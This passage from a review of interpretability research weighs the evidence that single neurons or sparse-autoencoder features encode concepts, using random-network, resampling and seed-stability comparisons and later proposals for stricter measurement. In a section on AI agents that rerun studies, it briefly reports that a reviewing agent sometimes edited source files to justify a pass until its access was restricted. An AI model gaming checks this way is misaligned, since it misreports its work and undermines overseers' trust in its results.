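A more demanding control uses neurons that the same method finds for another concept, as in the work on skill neurons. This rules out the explanation that the method just finds neurons that matter for everything. Both concepts should be tested with the same answer format. Otherwise, the neurons found for the first concept might only help with its format.

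An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but random weights. If the search finds an equally good neuron there, the finding is no evidence that the model learned the concept, since the network's design, the words in the text and the search itself are enough to produce it. This comparison works best for claims that a neuron detects a concept, because an untrained language model has no sensible behaviour for a neuron to influence.

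The table shows which comparisons each original study used. Random neurons and random sets share a column because the studies that used random neurons picked the same number of them as of selected neurons. A dash means the comparison was not part of the study's main evidence.

| Claim | Random neurons, same number | Matched by layer or activity | All neurons | Another concept | Untrained network |
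|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2017) | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Facts (2021) | For editing | Highly active neurons | – | Effects on other relations | – |
| Skills (2022) | Yes | – | The model's own answers | Yes | Yes |
| Safety (2024) | Yes | By layer | The fully safety-trained model | Helpfulness | – |
| Truth (2025) | On one of three tests | – | – | – | – |
| Hallucination (2025) | For detection only | – | Yes | – | – |

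None of the studies used random neurons matched by both layer and activity as a comparison, and only the study of skill neurons searched an untrained network. A filled cell in the table can still mean a weak test, such as the safety study's comparison with random neurons.

### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were random. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found coordinates that correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance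 level. A probe trained on the model's activations also did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. For that, the team proposed comparing the trained network with many random versions of itself:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The team applied this test to probes for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

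In a third test, the team used a small language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by enough that the final layers clearly passed the test.

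A network with random weights still preserves a good deal of information about its input. If a review contains the word "terrible", traces of that word remain in the activations, and a probe can learn to use them. That information is real, but it does not come from training the language model. The team makes this point about parts of speech, which can often be identified from the words alone.

This is a greater problem for probes with many inputs than for single neurons. In the search for skill neurons, the best neuron in an untrained model classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews barely better than chance. A probe can combine weak signals from hundreds of inputs, but a single neuron in a random network is unlikely to respond strongly to sentiment.

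According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that several explanations can fit the same results equally well. In one example, two nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Keeping only A or only B gives the right output every time, so "A does it" and "B does it" fit equally well, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Setting one node at a time while the other keeps working shows that both contribute. Hallucination neurons that have near-duplicates are in much the same situation.

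The team argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that people have introduced one method at a time. This is its reply to researchers who may feel that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The team does not require statistical tests for exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. On that view, OpenAI's researchers didn't need a test to notice the sentiment neuron, but they did need one to support their suggestion that such neurons are a general property of large networks.

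### Searches that change with the sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the result of a search for circuits depends on the examples used. Circuits are small sets of connections between a model's components that supposedly produce some behaviour. The researchers used three small language models and three tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and repeated each search on 100 resampled versions of the data. Each resample draws as many examples as the original contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all.

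The average intersection over union between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 at that level. Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. In a task about which year comes later, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086.

Much of the instability came from differences between inputs. When the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly for each input in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation was larger than the average in many cases. Small changes in the sample therefore moved connections above or below the cut-off for the circuit.

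Oddly, circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new prompts of the same kind (0.790) or reworded the old ones (0.799) than when they resampled the old ones. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. The difference probably also arises because a resample contains fewer distinct examples than a fresh dataset of the same size. The average for reworded prompts leaves out one of the three tasks, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

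Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across resamples is above 0.8. This standard is much stricter for very small circuits than for large ones, and several of theirs had fewer than ten connections. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. A circuit of 1,000 connections could have more than 100 of them replaced and still pass.

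The study examined connections, so it doesn't measure the stability of any of the six neuron claims. But most of its searches used variants of integrated gradients, the method used to find both knowledge neurons and truth neurons. Its average overlap is also similar to the overlap for hallucination neurons in a retest that resampled the training data.

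## How research practice has changed

As evidence against single-neuron claims built up, many researchers began to look for concepts represented by directions in activation space rather than by single neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Others kept studying single neurons but asked for better evidence.

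### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. An encoder turns the activations x into a long list z of mostly zeros, and a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Each entry of z is the activation of one *feature*, and the decoder has one direction per feature. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second is the L1 penalty, applied here to activations rather than a probe's weights, which keeps all but a few features inactive at a time. A typical dictionary has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has entries, and training it requires no labeled text.

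In the earlier example, concepts A, B and C share two neurons. A dictionary with those three directions needs one active feature to reconstruct the activations of a text containing only B, for a penalty of λ. A text with both A and B has the activations (0.5, 0.87) and needs two active features, for a penalty of 2λ. If A and B often occur together, a fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would halve that penalty. The objective favors short descriptions of the activations, which may not use the model's own concepts.

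The features that autoencoders find do at least differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports on an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The researchers also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found the neurons much harder to interpret.

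### Features for facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma-2 models. The same team had earlier found different neurons for different wordings of a fact. They cite their own earlier criticism of knowledge neurons, and criticism by Niu's and Hase's teams, as a reason to study features instead of neurons.

Removing the features selected for ParaRel facts lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85% of its original value, while suppressing knowledge neurons lowered it by about 45%. GPT-4o mini's predictions of the features' activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real activations, four times the figure for neurons.

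The 85% is for features of the residual stream, which also carries the output of attention and earlier layers, so a larger effect is unsurprising. Features extracted from the feed-forward activations are a fairer comparison, and they did only slightly worse. But the researchers remove a feature by replacing the real activations with a reconstruction, which is never exact, so some of the fall may come from the replacement rather than the missing feature.

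A selectivity test avoids this problem because it does not change the model. Chen and colleagues fed the models mixtures of facts, with between 0% and 100% drawn from five chosen relations. The activations of the features tied to those relations rose steadily with the percentage. The activations of the matching neurons were already well above zero when the mixture contained none of these facts, and they varied little.

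For the last comparison, they taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them. The figures are approximate. The first three are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Basis of the erasure | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 30% |
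| Features | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% |

The improvement on other wordings is large, and it addresses the same failure that this team had reported for neurons. However, the two methods differ in how finely they edit as well as in the unit they start from. The neuron method sets all of a neuron's output weights to zero, while the feature method picks out individual weights. A finer edit might do less damage to unrelated questions whichever unit it starts from.

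### Random networks, simple baselines and new seeds

Other researchers soon tested features in the ways that had cast doubt on claims about neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, then used it to predict which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, although the scores differed more in small models.

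Autoencoder features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, even in deep layers, while features from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compares features from a trained and a randomised Pythia-70m and reports only small similarities. The autoencoders therefore find something that training produced, but a good explanation score is not evidence of this. A feature that responds to one token is easy to explain, and even a random network passes on information about its input tokens.

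Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

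The researchers then trained autoencoders on real models, with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. One of the three restricted versions is a weaker control than it sounds, because its directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), far more than a random direction would be likely to have in thousands of dimensions.

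Researchers also compare features with methods that need much less computation. Kantamneni's team found that features had no advantage over ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). In a standard probing test that Ye and colleagues ran on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoder features scored 0.879, the model's own feed-forward neurons 0.876, and a transformer with random weights 0.837.

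The most direct parallel with the neuron studies is about stability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. With 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. This is an intersection over union of 0.18 (0.3/1.7), compared with 0.45 to 0.69 for hallucination neurons selected from resampled data.

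These overlaps measure different things, since one covers a whole dictionary and the other a short list. In practice, repeating a neuron search means choosing from the same neurons, whereas training a new autoencoder creates new units. The overlap between autoencoder runs was higher with the L1 penalty than with the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of active features. It rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. Many features that appeared in only one run still had good explanations, so any single run misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose advise treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model really uses.

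### The case for neurons

If features are unstable and require a lot of compute, neurons become a more attractive alternative. Ye and colleagues scored neurons and features on the eight measures of a standard benchmark and found similar results, with features slightly ahead on some measures. People who read the top examples found meaningful concepts about as easily among neurons as among features. Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers compare any new kind of feature with the model's own neurons first.

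Part of the neuron's poor reputation came from a mismatched comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier work had used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's *output*, where the network has no reason to line up a concept with one coordinate. Switching to the activations inside the layer made the resulting circuits about 100 times smaller. To judge a circuit, Arora and colleagues hold every other unit at its average and compute

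faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none)/(m_model − m_none)

where m is the model's preference for the right verb form and "none" means that all units are held at their averages. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons brought this close to 1, and holding those 200 at their averages removed almost the whole preference. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

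This is good evidence that neurons are reasonable units for tracing a computation, at least on sentences built from four templates. It doesn't support the claim that a single neuron encodes a concept like grammar, because the circuit contains 200 neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some features in learned dictionaries nearly copy single neurons. They studied 13 public transcoders, which are relatives of the autoencoder that learn to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In these transcoders, a distinct group of features had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to both the input direction and the output direction of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* may have found few matches partly because it counted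 features without measuring how often they were active, and partly because its autoencoder was applied to the residual stream.

Copies of neurons also made up a large share of the features that recurred between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 65,000 features each from different seeds, about 13,000 features recurred, and 9,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, about 15 times as many, only about 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those were copies.

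Neurons did badly on rare and specific concepts. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder had a feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while almost no neuron did. Yet a probe on the neurons detected the same phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the phrases had their own neurons. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of features, but their weaker activations were harder to interpret, as expected if a neuron has one main meaning and several lesser ones.

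A compromise is to treat groups of neurons as the unit of analysis. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports groups that were as interpretable as autoencoder features and better at steering a model's output. They also outperformed the simple method of subtracting average activations, which had worked well for sentiment. The same neuron can belong to several groups, so this approach doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning.

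### Proposals for stricter evidence

Definitions have also become more demanding. In the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing that activation moves the output towards or away from blue things. This definition doesn't require that the neuron be necessary or that another search would find it.

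The most detailed proposal also dates from November 2026. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) argues that reading a concept from neurons should count as a measurement only if it comes with a stated population of texts, a unit of noise, evidence that the numbers reflect the model and not the prompts, and, for comparisons during training, the smallest detectable change.

Wilam tried this on a programming model, OpenCoder-1.5B, with 188 elements of the language Python. For the "for" loop, set A contains loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in comments, and set C contains ordinary code. Names, nesting and surrounding code vary at the rates found in a large public collection. Each activation x becomes

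z = (x − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. Suppose a neuron has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary code. If it averages 2.5 on loops and 1.5 on the word "for" elsewhere, the z values are 3 and 1, and the entry is 2. Subtracting set B removes whatever the word alone contributes.

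To measure noise, Wilam generates all the prompts twice. The two profiles of a concept had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Nine checks determine what a profile can be used for, and two of them can rule it out altogether. In one of these, Wilam shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the real profile must be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The real profile was typically about ten times as large as the shuffled profiles' 95th percentile.

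The method can answer questions that a list of top neurons leaves open. Wilam defined the carriers of a concept as the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. The carriers of "for" in a loop and of "for" inside a list expression overlapped by about a quarter, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two readings of the same concept. For 14 of the 16 concepts tested, suppressing the carriers harmed next-token prediction more than suppressing random sets of neurons of the same size. The median difference was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by an extra third.

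Wilam reports that some checks came out badly. Changing the mixture of surrounding code moved the profiles more than twice as far as redrawing the prompts did, so the result depends on what counts as ordinary code. The number of carriers, 7,373, follows from the 5% rule and does not measure how many neurons a concept needs. The approach will also be harder to apply to truth or safety, because no grammar lists the forms that a true statement or a dangerous request can take.

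In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues rated whole families of methods in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They asked whether a targeted test could prove a method's claims wrong, whether the method finds the same mechanism again, and whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Concept bottleneck models, in the second row below, are built to base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled.

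| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the "yes" for probing applies more to a probe's accuracy than to the neurons it selects. Accuracy usually stays about the same when someone repeats the study, but a sparse probe often selects different neurons, as the retests of hallucination neurons showed.

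### Rerunning studies with AI agents

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe, in *The Story is Not the Science*, an AI agent that checks an interpretability study by reading it, running its code and filling in a checklist. They tried it on 10 human-written code repositories and 20 projects produced by AI agents, 10 of them replications of published work.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, mostly because code did not run, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The most common consistency fault was a missing test of statistical significance. Some faults could not be seen in the written report. One project's correlation came from only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, and a rerun on all the data gave 0.72 instead of 0.66. Another project's conclusion was that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained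 −4.2% of the model's performance.

These percentages don't estimate how much of the published literature is wrong. Two-thirds of the projects were machine-made, a missing software package could count as a failure, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the agent. Projects can also easily fail at least one check when there are many. If ten independent checks each had a 20% failure rate, 89% of projects would fail at least one.

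As a reviewer, the agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. It took between half an hour and an hour, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for people. The 20 problems it missed included a figure that a report presented as an average over several tasks but that came from only one. In early runs the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the researchers had to restrict its access.

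By August 2026, AI agents could also design retests themselves. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code. The systems had to choose data, methods and controls, run the experiments and interpret the results. Human experts then scored the quality of the work.

The team's own system, Mechanist, scored 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 points above those of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Mechanist's scores varied by topic, from 90% on models that combine text and images to 67% on safety. These figures measure how well the systems carried out the retests, not how many of the 16 claims held up.

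A retest that starts only from a paper's claim extends the original study more than it repeats it. If the retest succeeds, the finding does not depend on the original team's choices, but if it fails, someone still has to find out which choice mattered. Much of the work that once discouraged retests is now quick. In an afternoon, an agent can suppress matched random neurons, repeat a search with new seeds or train a probe without the selected neurons. People still have to notice when a test measures something other than the named concept.

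### What new studies take from old critiques

Some recent papers cite the critiques but still look for single neurons that encode concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies models that process tables of data, explains the argument for superposition, then looks for single-concept neurons because autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for matching neurons to named concepts, gives a similar reason. Looking for these neurons is defensible because some neurons do specialise, but the compute needed to train autoencoders is not evidence that a given neuron has one meaning.

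Other studies changed their methods in response to the critique. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, assume that a neuron may have several meanings. Their system sorts a neuron's activations into groups, explains each group separately and revises the explanations against the neuron's real activations. The revised explanations matched those activations better than single explanations did. The truth-neuron study only partly addressed the critique of knowledge neurons. It added tests on separate questions but still used a filter adjusted by hand.

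Technical lessons have spread more slowly than the general idea of polysemantic neurons. Dalvi and colleagues added an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty in 2018, but seven years later the search for hallucination neurons used L1 alone, and its critics rediscovered that L1 alone drops near-duplicate neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest's 2019 deletion test is easy to run and informative, but none of the five later claims is based on it.

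Critiques can also become inaccurate as they spread. Wilam writes that lists of neurons, such as knowledge neurons, are rarely tested causally, but Dai and colleagues ran such tests in the original knowledge neurons paper by suppressing and amplifying the neurons they had identified.

This history could be read as the same error repeated under new names, in which researchers search for a striking unit and name it after a concept, and someone else makes the strict comparisons later. The pattern fits the claims about truth and hallucination, but it only partly fits autoencoders. Their features received names and good scores before other teams compared them with random networks and new seeds, but the developers of an early autoencoder did compare it with a random network. Heap and colleagues recount that the explanation scores distinguished the trained network from the random one in a one-layer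 transformer but failed to do so in larger transformers.

The other interpretation is that this is ordinary scientific self-correction, and the speed of some retests supports it. The first direct test of the sentiment neuron came about two years after the original claim, while the first broad retest of hallucination neurons came after four months. But truth neurons still have no direct retest, so correction depends on whether researchers are interested enough to test a claim again.

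The field as a whole has corrected itself more than it has repeated its mistakes, mainly because its claims have changed. Recent defenders of neurons don't claim that one neuron holds one concept. Arora and colleagues need about 200 neurons for a simple grammar rule, Shabalin and Piotrowski limit their case to a neuron's strongest activations, and Wilam says explicitly that a concept's carriers are a measurement, not a claim that neurons are concepts. The repeated mistakes are more in how new claims are first published, since the researchers making them could have run most of the decisive tests themselves.
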